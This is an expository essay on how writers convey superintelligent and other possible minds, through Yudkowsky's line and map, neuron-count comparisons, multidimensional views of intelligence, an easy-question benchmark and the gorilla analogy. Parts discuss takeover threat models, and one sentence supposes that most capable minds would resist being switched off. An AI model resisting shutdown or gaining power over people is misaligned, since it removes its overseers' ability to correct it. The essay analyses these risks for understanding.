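# How writers try to make superintelligent and other possible minds imaginable: analogies, thought experiments and direct experience

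## What there is to convey about a very different mind

Superintelligence usually means a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Philosophers, computer scientists and essayists have written about such minds for decades. Readers have never had such a mind and cannot easily imagine it, just as they cannot easily imagine the experience of a bat, an alien or a human being of the far future. To help readers imagine these minds, writers have drawn diagrams, compared humans with gorillas and ants, told a story about decoding a signal from space, appealed to the reader's happiest memory, made a case for psychedelic experience, and pointed to machines that anyone can play against or talk to. The writers are not all trying to convey the same thing.

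A very different mind is hard to convey because people know about minds only from other people and, less directly, from animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, remarked in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that in everyday life we deal socially only with other humans, so the intelligences we meet all fall within the human range. Our words for describing minds come from the same experience. A writer who says that a machine "wants" something is using a word for human wanting, which comes with hunger, impatience and disappointment, and has no other vocabulary to use instead.

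Borrowing of this kind easily turns into anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that may lack them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of saying that a vending machine is taking a long time to "think" about someone's hot chocolate. He also quotes an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and presumably didn't consider whether a giant insect would. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be stranger than the monster. An alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury or offspring, whereas an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

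### Superintelligence and other possible minds

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Most later writers start from this definition. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual could, because Bostrom does not count them as intellects and because they perform worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

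Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind. They reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Many readers start from Einstein, who falls well short of either definition. Genewein and colleagues also insist that such a system would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence. A writer can therefore mislead readers by portraying a superintelligence as either a very clever professor or a god.

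In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. (Today's companies do not qualify as the collective form: by the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry based on the book, the group must vastly outstrip every current cognitive system.)

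*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these minds to bakers, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It also gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it about ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Both cases start from a number, but it is much less obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten. A reader who hears "a million times faster" can use arithmetic to form a picture, though perhaps a bad one. Quality allows no such arithmetic, and Bostrom describes it by comparison with the gap between humans and other animals and the gap between people who have some cognitive ability and people who lack it.

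"Possible minds" are all the minds that could exist, whether or not they ever have, including human, animal, alien and artificial ones. Superintelligences, if they can exist, are among them. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine a space that contains all possible minds, with the human ones in a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together in this space because their brains had the same layered cortex built from the same types of neuron, even though they seem to us about as different as two people can be. A mind can be far outside the human cluster without being cleverer than we are, as a bat's presumably is. Discussions of AI often conflate being very different from us with being very intelligent.

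### Reading about a taste and tasting it

Someone who has never eaten durian, a large spiny fruit from Southeast Asia, can read that its flesh is sweet and as soft as custard, with a hint of onion. She could then probably pick durian out of a row of samples, but she understands the description only by recalling foods she has already eaten. Philosophers call what she learned by reading knowledge by description. When she tastes durian, she gains knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from experiencing the thing oneself.

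Most attempts to convey an unfamiliar mind rely on description, and the most common tool is analogy, which applies a relation known from one case to a less familiar one. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) describes the life of a "posthuman", a being whose health, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a present-day human could reach without new technology. This being listens to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Readers know how much better Mozart is than background music and have to imagine the same improvement over Mozart. They learn roughly how large the improvement is supposed to be, but not what the music sounds like.

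The passage around that line is a thought experiment, an imagined situation from which the reader is asked to draw a conclusion. Bostrom asks you to imagine that you can concentrate better, you remember names when you need them, and your friends find you more fun. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday, stronger than ever, and discuss with your contemporaries thoughts that no unaugmented human could think. He wants the reader to conclude that becoming posthuman could be good for us. The early steps are easy to follow because they stay inside the human range, and Bostrom admits that beyond them our ability to imagine such a life concretely "trails off". That seems right, and it limits the method, because readers can accept that there are thoughts they cannot think but have to take the value of those thoughts largely on trust.

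Acquaintance would overcome this limit, but nobody can arrange it. Bostrom opens the same essay with a line from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who supposed that a person who had known for one hour what it was to be an angel would loathe returning to this world, even to its brightest throne. Some writers propose altered states as the nearest substitute. An altered state is a marked temporary change in the character of one's experience, for instance through psychedelic drugs. It certainly acquaints a person with something unfamiliar, but the claim that this resembles the experience of any other mind needs its own argument.

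### Four questions for comparing the attempts

Four questions serve as a yardstick for the rest of this report. None of the writers discussed proposed this list, and some would no doubt draw it up differently.

- How capable is the mind? The capability gap is how much more one mind can find out or bring about than another.
- How different is it in kind? This concerns how a mind is built, what it perceives and what it wants, as opposed to how much it can do.
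- What is it like from the inside, if it is like anything? The wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "what it is like", and the short name for the answer is felt character.
- How would it stand towards us? That includes both how it would treat humans and what power it would have over them.

An answer to one of these is often no answer to another. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats the best human players with ease, so at chess the capability gap is large and beyond dispute. From its victories nobody can work out whether there is anything it is like to be Stockfish. Most people would say there is not, but they do not say so because of its rating, and a version that played twice as well would leave the matter where it was. (Nor is Stockfish a superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, excluded the chess computer Deep Blue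 on the ground that it was clever in one narrow domain. He added that even there it was not vastly better than the best humans, which no longer holds for chess programs, but the first reason is enough.)

Bostrom defines superintelligence by its capabilities. His 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and his 2014 definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. A reader could therefore understand either definition and still not know whether a superintelligence has any experiences to imagine.

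A mind's capability also does not settle how it would treat us. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He thinks a superintelligence could plausibly have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel, and that it is possible for one to care only about making paperclips. One might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate whoever understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. His reply shows that such an agent is conceivable, but not how likely anyone is to build one, and he does not claim otherwise.

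The separation is less clear for power. A mind that can out-plan everyone and invent new technologies would plausibly be very powerful, as Bostrom argues in the 2003 paper. A large capability gap therefore affects what such a mind could do to us, though we can't infer from the gap what it would choose to do.

Difference in kind also needs to be distinguished from capability, as recent work on language models, the programs behind chatbots, shows. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things people mean when they call such systems alien. Some mean that the systems can do more than humans or have an unfamiliar profile of strengths. Others mean that the systems' goals might diverge from ours, or that they may produce ideas humans were unlikely to reach but can follow once someone states them. The paper focuses on a stronger possibility,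 that a model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside the model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by interfering with it, yet still be unable to say what it distinguishes. Whether trained models contain any such distinctions is an open empirical question. A model that did would not need to be especially capable. Performance measures would not detect this difference from human minds, and ordinary description, which relies on human concepts, could point to it without explaining it.

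### Warning, attracting, understanding

Writers go to this trouble for different reasons, and many do it to warn people. One example is a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* Its author believes that the public cares little about losing control of AI partly because superintelligence is so hard to grasp, with no figure to represent it as Einstein represents human genius. The author compares the existing arguments to a flammable gas with no smell. Gas suppliers add an odour so that people notice a leak, and the author wants words that would do the same for the risk, arousing a fear on a par with being trapped in a lion's den without requiring a long book or a whole television series.

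The post then considers the pictures people already use. The author grants that comparisons with Stockfish or financial markets convey powerlessness, but they are narrow, and the step from a chess program to something that outdoes us at every activity seems so extreme that listeners laugh. Stories about criminals or governments misusing AI are frightening enough, but they still have a human in charge. One commenter suggested imagining a disaster film that stops before the hopeful ending, with only a dead planet left. The author replied that picturing the destruction was easy but didn't help, because it explained nothing about the mind that had caused it. In terms of the four questions, the film shows what happens when a mind stands badly towards us, but not how capable that mind is.

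One weakness of the request is that its measure of success is fear. A lion frightens people because it is a hungry animal, which a superintelligence need not resemble in any way. An image could frighten readers and still leave them with a worse idea of a superintelligence than they had before. Another commenter was not sure of wanting the feeling at all, and preferred some intellectual distance to being depressed.

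Bostrom's essay on posthumans has nearly the opposite purpose. He wants to make some lives far beyond the human range attractive to readers, or at least persuade them that such lives would be very much worth living. Above all, he needs to convey what those lives would feel like, so the lion's den is no use to him. A reader convinced that posthumans would be immensely capable, but with no sense that it might be good to be one, would have missed his point.

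Still other writers want to understand consciousness, or to work out what we might owe to minds unlike our own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose psychology follows the architecture of the human brain but developed in a highly unconventional way. Emma might suffer "alien harms", which humans cannot suffer or even imagine suffering. The paper explains the idea by comparison with animals, some of which have capacities for consciousness very different from ours. Because the danger here is to Emma, a vivid picture of her power over humans would not help her makers recognise that they were hurting her.

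## Yudkowsky's line of intelligence and map of possible minds

In 2008 Yudkowsky published two drawings, a line and a map. He drew the line to persuade people that machines could be much further ahead of Einstein in intelligence than Einstein was ahead of anyone else. The map is about how minds could differ in kind.

### The line

Yudkowsky's line of intelligence is a horizontal line with a mouse near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot", and then Einstein, so close to the village idiot that their labels nearly touch. The line continues across the rest of the page with nothing marked on it. In his lectures, Yudkowsky often began with a different version, which has the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right, because that is how the scale looks to someone who deals only with other people.

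Yudkowsky justifies placing Einstein and the village idiot close together by comparing their brains. Both had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls whatever made Einstein better at physics "engine tweaks". Their brain designs are much more like each other than like a chimpanzee's, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which man was the genius.

To accept the drawing, a reader has to stop seeing Einstein as the top of the scale, which can be difficult. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said of the diagram that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He had read science fiction since childhood, and on the right he pictured Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels that deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax, and Jupiter Brains, which are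 computers the size of a planet.

Yudkowsky admits that this is generalising from fiction. His better argument for the empty stretch of line is that human brains are badly suited to science. They evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He compares doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. That is a decent reason to think there is room to the right of Einstein, but it doesn't show how much, and Yudkowsky chose how far to continue the line. A reader of the original post, in a comment headed *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, pointed out that the line became dotted towards the right. Dots conventionally mean projection, so Hofstadter may have expected the last real case to sit where the dots began.

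The spacing matters because some people read the line as a forecast, and *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents it as one. If machines move along the line at a steady pace, they take a long time to get from mouse to chimpanzee, then pass from village idiot to Einstein almost at once. Yudkowsky also shows a version he rejects, in which mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor and so on are evenly spaced. Someone picturing that version would expect a long, comfortable interval between the first machine as clever as an average person and the first as clever as a professor.

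### From mouse to human in neurons

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* claims that in "any objective terms we choose", the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. One of the measures it lists, the number of neurons, is easy to check.

A house mouse has about 71 million neurons in its brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives approximately 86 billion for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. On a line with one centimetre for each billion neurons, the mouse is less than a millimetre from the left end, the chimpanzee is at 28 centimetres and the human is at 86. The gap between chimpanzee and human is about twice the gap between mouse and chimpanzee.

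On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. If each factor of ten takes up ten centimetres, the mouse and the chimpanzee are 26 centimetres apart, because a chimpanzee has nearly 400 times as many neurons as a mouse. The chimpanzee and the human are 5 centimetres apart, because a human has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is now five times as wide as the gap between chimpanzee and human, though it was half as wide on the linear scale.

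Differences between people change in the same way. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the well-known figure of 86 billion to a study of just four men, whose counts ran from about 79 to 95 billion. Another group used the same technique on five women and found between 62 and 72 billion. None of the nine had any cognitive impairment, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the lack of overlap, which may come from errors in the measurements. Even among the four men, the spread is 17 centimetres on the first line, more than half the distance from mouse to chimpanzee. On the logarithmic line it is less than one centimetre. The human range is therefore trivial on one scale and considerable on the other. (Nobody suggests that the man with 95 billion was an Einstein, which is a reason to doubt that neuron counts measure what the line is about.)

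Elephants add to the doubt. Their brains have about 251 billion neurons, which puts them two and a half metres from the left end of the first line, far beyond Einstein. But about 97% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee's cortex at an estimated 8 billion, so if only cortical neurons count, the elephant belongs to the left of the chimpanzee. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the mouse's 14 million, which puts the chimpanzee halfway between mouse and human.

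| Unit | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion | 58 billion | Chimpanzee to human |
| Factors of ten, whole brain | 2.6 | 0.5 | Mouse to chimpanzee |
| Neurons in the cortex | 8 billion | 8 billion | About equal |
| Factors of ten, cortex | 2.8 | 0.3 | Mouse to chimpanzee |

The right unit for a forecast would be one in which progress is steady. If size were all that mattered, engineers who could make artificial brains ten times larger every decade would need 26 years to get from a mouse-sized brain to a chimpanzee-sized one, and 5 more to reach human size. If they instead added a billion neurons a year, they would need 28 years and then another 58. The drawing gives no reason to prefer either schedule.

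On Yudkowsky's own scale, distance means difference in brain design, which he doesn't measure. His anatomical argument also applies to mice. The same reader who discussed the dotted line noticed that they too have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by that standard the distance from mouse to Einstein is also tiny. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a research review, likewise reports that almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice also occur in primates. The reader thought this strengthened Yudkowsky's point, and in one way it does, because it leaves even more room for other designs. But it also removes his reason for placing the village idiot so much closer to Einstein than to the chimpanzee.

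Another reader wanted the scale to measure performance instead, because small changes in brain design had greatly improved what people could do. By that standard, Einstein might be far from the village idiot, who wouldn't have worked out general relativity even if he had lived for a thousand years.

### Whether intelligence has one dimension

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, thinks no unit will help. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he complains that people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that rises from a small animal to a genius, so a mind beyond the genius looks like the obvious next step. He challenges us to rank eight animals from least to most intelligent, among them an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a blue whale. Zoologists measure many kinds of animal thinking, but they have no single measure that would settle the order. A squirrel, though dim in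 other respects, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do.

Kevin Kelly goes too far when he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He says that squirrels exceed humans in one kind of cognition, and if we can compare minds one ability at a time, we can also ask whether some mind might beat us at all of them. Kelly expects that none will, because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do nothing best. That rule is reasonable when size and budget are fixed, but much weaker when they aren't. A phone can contain a calculator as good as a dedicated one, and a large enough machine could contain many specialised parts.

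In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. To turn this into a single number, you would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each and combine the results. One scoring model might give a system 3.56, but another with different types and weights will give a very different score and be about as plausible.

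The choice of weights can change which mind scores higher. Suppose machine A scores 9 out of 10 at engineering and 2 at reading pictures, while person B scores 5 and 6. A wins by 7.25 to 5.25 if engineering counts for three quarters of the total, but B wins by 5.75 to 3.75 if reading pictures does. People tend to choose weights that favour human abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we seldom mark ourselves down for being unable to detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering.

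They suggest asking instead how familiar an intelligence is. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either because it shares neither biological needs nor an evolutionary history with us. A strange intelligence may be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and within a single task it may combine unusual insight with mistakes that few humans would make. One absurd failure therefore doesn't show that a system is stupid. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence that an AI has broad ability, because the link between IQ puzzles and other abilities holds at best for humans.

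In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao complains instead that people take traits they see in themselves but understand poorly, such as intelligence, intentionality and self-awareness, and put "super" in front of them. They often justify this with something they can count. For example, they reason that if a person can think two moves ahead in a game and a machine might think thirty, there must be such a thing as superintelligence. Rao replies that, by this measure, a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

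The bus schedule is a good answer to arguments of that form. But Rao also holds that talk of superintelligence makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, and he saw no reason to think so of GPT-3, one of the leading language models when he wrote. In terms of the four questions, he won't discuss how capable the mind is until someone has shown that it has a felt character. One reader avoided the disputed words and asked whether future machines could understand what is going on, make plans, change the plans when they fail and invent new technology. One can answer that without knowing whether the machines experience anything. A bus schedule can't do any of those things; it can't reroute the bus when a bridge closes. Rao's charge holds against writers who never say what their "super" version could do, but it is much weaker against those who do.

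### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel named everyday visual scenes among the things that AI systems struggle to interpret reliably. In November, Google researchers published evidence on this point in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

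The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a seed question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers also required that the task be easy to explain and that failing it look absurd.

On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then gave credit for a family of questions only if a model succeeded consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants. The five models averaged 85.8% by this stricter measure, although all of them could solve something in every family when one success in four was enough. Part of the drop would occur even if errors fell at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers,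 and extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

The researchers contrast these mistakes with what language models had recently achieved, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a system is hard to place on Yudkowsky's line, because its contest performance would put it to the right of nearly every human programmer, while its worst mistakes with the coffee mugs would put it to the left of a child.

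Because the researchers kept only seed questions that some model had already failed, the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Particular weaknesses also may not last. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, once reported that ordinary people outperformed every model, with 83.7% for a sample of nine people against 81.9% for the best model at the time. That claim has since been crossed out.

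### What a single ranking can still do

One can accept that minds differ in many ways and still defend ranking them on a single line of intelligence, much as the decathlon ranks athletes. Officials use a scoring table to turn each athlete's ten results into one total. The table is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would sometimes produce a different champion. But an athlete who wins all ten events wins the decathlon under every sensible table.

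The same is true of minds. If we add a machine C to the earlier example, with 9 for engineering and 8 for reading pictures, it beats person B whatever weights we choose, because it is better at both tasks. So we can say that C has more power to reach goals without a neutral way of weighing them. This doesn't imply that C and B differ only in amount, since they might work on entirely different principles.

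Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, is close to this case, since it greatly exceeds humans in virtually all fields. "Virtually" allows exceptions, so someone who cared about almost nothing except neon signs could still rank a superintelligence below us if neon signs were its one weakness. For most purposes that wouldn't matter. A person worried about losing control of AI has reason to care about planning, persuasion and invention, and can rank minds by those abilities without claiming that the ranking is neutral. Comparisons between humans and gorillas depend on a ranking of this kind.

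Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably reply that no such machine is likely. They expect humans to keep some areas of strength as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. They may be right, but their forecast about which machines will exist doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. The struck-out claim on SimpleBench is slight evidence against the forecast.

The defence supports the order of minds in the drawing, with some possible minds beyond Einstein, but not the distances between them, including the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein and the huge one beyond Einstein. Anyone who uses the line to argue that machines will cross the human range quickly needs a separate argument about the speed of progress.

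### The map

Yudkowsky's map shows the space of all possible minds as a sphere, drawn as a large circle. Inside it is a smaller region for posthuman minds, inside that an ellipse for transhuman minds, and inside the ellipse a dot for all human beings. Yudkowsky uses "transhuman" for minds that might be much smarter than ours but would still be people as we understand people. Posthuman minds are everything that a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere has room for artificial minds too odd to be even posthuman. The sphere floats in a larger space of optimisation processes, which steer towards certain results whether or not they are minds. Natural selection is in this larger space, near the bottom of the map.

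This map is a more elaborate version of the space in which Bostrom put Hannah Arendt next to Benny Hill. Yudkowsky drew it for people who had asked him what AIs would be like. He called this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural group, as humans do. Having a word for "AI", he wrote, is like having a word for everything that isn't a duck. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes this mistake as imagining AIs to be a weird tribe across the river and asking about their peculiar customs.

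The map requires readers to give up more than the line does. Most of us predict what someone will do by imagining ourselves in their place, and Yudkowsky warns that this will generally give the wrong answer for a mind picked from elsewhere on the map. He offers no equally convenient replacement. We would have to reason from how the particular mind works, which is impossible for a mind that nobody has designed yet.

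Yudkowsky suggested that two artificial minds might have less in common than a human has with a petunia. Humans and petunias at least share ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the fuel used by cells. One reader agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but objected to the example, because every English document contains the word "the", and this doesn't make *Hamlet* more similar to a restaurant menu than to a Russian novel. Shared parts are a poor guide to similarity. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's point that Einstein and the village idiot both have a cerebellum.

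The map has no axes, so its distances mean even less than those on the line. Nor are its regions fixed. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, quotes another description by Yudkowsky in which the human circle lies inside a slightly larger one for all biological life. The first version has no obvious place for a cat, as one of its readers noticed. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, also quotes Ivan Havel, who proposed a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes have a numerical scale, some only "better" and "worse", and some only "yes" and "no". Each intelligence is a point in this space, and Yudkowsky's line is then a single direction through it. (Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist, manages with two axes in a diagram of his own.)

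The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed describing the space of possible minds in 1984, before any of these drawings were made, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman held that the space has many discontinuities, so it is neither a continuum nor neatly divided into things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the results by the virtual machines at work in them, meaning roughly how their software is organised, as opposed to their hardware.

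The map's smooth ovals would be misleading if small changes to a mind could stop it working. The ovals suggest that one could move from human to transhuman to posthuman in small steps, with a working mind at each one. But deleting one character from a computer program may have no effect, or it may stop the program from running. If minds are similar, the nearest neighbour of a brilliant mind could fail to work at all, and there might be no series of working minds between us and some of the others.

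### Counting possible minds

Yampolskiy takes the comparison with programs literally. He thinks materialists must accept that an accurate software simulation of a brain would be a mind, and if it would, we can treat every mind as a program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a number, so each possible mind has its own number, though some numbers encode no mind.

He then proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with a mind whose favourite number is 7 and making copies whose favourite numbers are 8, 9 and so on. The proof works if, as he assumes, knowing a single different fact makes a different mind. But the copies are otherwise identical, so a large number of minds doesn't guarantee variety.

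Another of Yampolskiy's proofs is less convincing. A human mind has only a finite number of possible states, and some minds have many more, so he concludes that no human could ever fully understand those minds. That depends on what "fully understand" means. I can't hold every state of a very large counter in my head, but anyone can understand that it adds one each time you press a button.

Yudkowsky's counting argument needs only a finite number of minds. There are 2 to the power n possible descriptions n bits long, and including all the shorter ones less than doubles the total. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky considers every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, so the number of possible descriptions is about 300 billion digits long. He argues that a claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does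 X has that many chances to be true. Arbital's version uses a billion yes-or-no design choices, which gives a smaller number but leads to the same conclusion.

"Chances" is a loose word here, because a claim can have infinitely many chances to fail and still be true. The square of every even number is even, for example. Some claims about all minds may be just as certain. If all minds are programs, no mind can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved that no program can. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by saying only that there is a mind with "almost any" logically consistent property. The number of possible minds is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that every AI will be benevolent, or that every AI will want to survive, but it can't refute them.

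A single counterexample refutes a claim about every possible mind, and Yudkowsky describes how to construct one when the claim is that some argument would persuade them all. A mind is a physical system, and some physical process takes it from hearing the argument to accepting it. If that process is changed, the resulting system hears the same argument and rejects it. Yudkowsky is arguing against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would be persuaded to adopt the right morality. This argument is stronger than the one based on the number of possible minds, because it doesn't depend on how many there are. One could still object that a system altered in this way might no longer reason well enough to count as a mind. The objection has some force if the system now rejects the argument that two and two make four. It has less if the system merely doesn't care about other people's suffering,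 because that seems compatible with being good at almost everything else.

### Which minds people will build

Even if Yudkowsky is right that the human dot is a minute fraction of the map, it doesn't follow that an AI will almost certainly be nothing like us. That would follow if its makers were picking a point on the map at random.

A page of a thousand characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, can be filled in about 10 to the power 1,431 ways, nearly all of them gibberish. Yet almost every page in a library makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. Someone who estimated the library's contents by counting possible pages would be wrong about nearly every book.

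To find the probability that an AI has some property, we would have to estimate how likely people are to build each possible design, then add up the probabilities of the designs that have the property. We can't get these probabilities by counting designs, because they depend on what engineers know how to make, what data they have, what companies can sell and what governments allow.

Some of this suggests that language models lie closer to the human dot than a randomly chosen mind would, since developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity, where an intelligence acts as we do, from inward familiarity, where it does so by the same mechanisms. Training on human writing favours outward familiarity, at least in conversation, but needn't produce inward familiarity. A model that can help with research mathematics but miscounts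 coffee mugs probably doesn't see mugs the way we do.

In *A Taxonomy of Minds*, Kevin Kelly fills in the map by listing kinds of mind, including a human mind that runs very fast, a global mind made of many simpler ones, a general intelligence without self-awareness, and a "guardian angel" that exists to improve its owner's mind and is useless to anyone else. The list helps the imagination more than a vast empty sphere does, because readers can picture someone wanting to build each kind. But it includes only the kinds Kelly thought of, and he doesn't estimate which will come first.

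The vast number of possible minds can also be a reason for optimism. Arbital notes that we can still ask what most of them would be like. Even if most capable minds would resist being switched off, for instance, the size of the space suggests that there may be exceptions. Engineers would then have to find and build one, and how difficult that would be depends on their methods.

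## Comparing humans facing superintelligence with gorillas and ants

Writers often convey what a superintelligence would mean for us by comparing our position to that of gorillas, which already share the planet with far more capable humans.

Bostrom gave a short version of the gorilla comparison in a radio interview, KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015). He said that the fate of gorillas is in our hands because of our intelligence, not our muscles or claws, and that machines more intelligent than humans could similarly be very powerful relative to us. He is more definite in his 2014 book, as summarized in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014). The summary says that such a machine "could" become very powerful, and that our fate "would" then depend on what it does.

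In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have more power over the future of gorillas than gorillas have. (Observed)
2. They have it because they are more intelligent. (Inferred)
3. A machine could exceed people in intelligence as people exceed gorillas. (Pictured)
4. The future of humanity could then depend on the machine more than on people. (Inferred, by analogy)

Gorillas' survival depends on humans, who cut down the forests gorillas live in, hunt them for meat and pay the rangers who protect them.

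Nobody has seen a machine that far ahead of us, and the comparison with gorillas is no evidence that one is possible. But there are decent reasons to think so that don't depend on the comparison. Bostrom told the interviewer that brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits of information processing, and that machines could outdo them as a tractor outdoes muscle. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adds that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and that the whole brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull.

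The claim that intelligence explains our power is harder to check, because we have only one species like ours to look at. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, looks at other species for evidence. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are presumably cleverer, yet leopards quite often kill them. Carlsmith makes the same point with mice, whose fate chimpanzees never controlled. So the cleverer animal doesn't generally rule the others. Something about humans in particular gave them control, and the post leaves open whether there is a similar threshold above human intelligence.

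Gorillas also had no say in how humans turned out. Computer scientist Stuart Russell calls our situation "the gorilla problem". In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he describes the ancestors of gorillas as having accidentally created the lineage that led to us. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to build and how to train it, and can decide against building it. Bostrom says our great advantage is that we get to make the first move. Carlsmith agrees that this is an important difference, but doubts that some control over the process guarantees the result we want.

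Our dependence on a machine doesn't imply that it would harm us. The AI researcher Richard Ngo adds the missing premises in *AGI safety from first principles*, where he calls his version of the gorilla argument the "second species" argument. He argues that the machines would pursue long-term, large-scale goals of their own, and that by default those goals would conflict with what we want. Both premises are claims about how engineers will train AI systems and how well the training will work, so the comparison with gorillas can't establish them.

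### Barnett's case against analogies

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, objected in 2024 to nearly all comparisons of this kind. He listed ten he had come across and complained that people treat them as arguments even though they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave.

One of his examples came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who had repeated a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when small and still tear off your face as an adult, however well you brought it up. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that an AI could turn on its makers, but thought it no better than the retriever as a guide to whether one will. (In Cotra's example the ape stands for the machine, while in Bostrom's it stands for us.)

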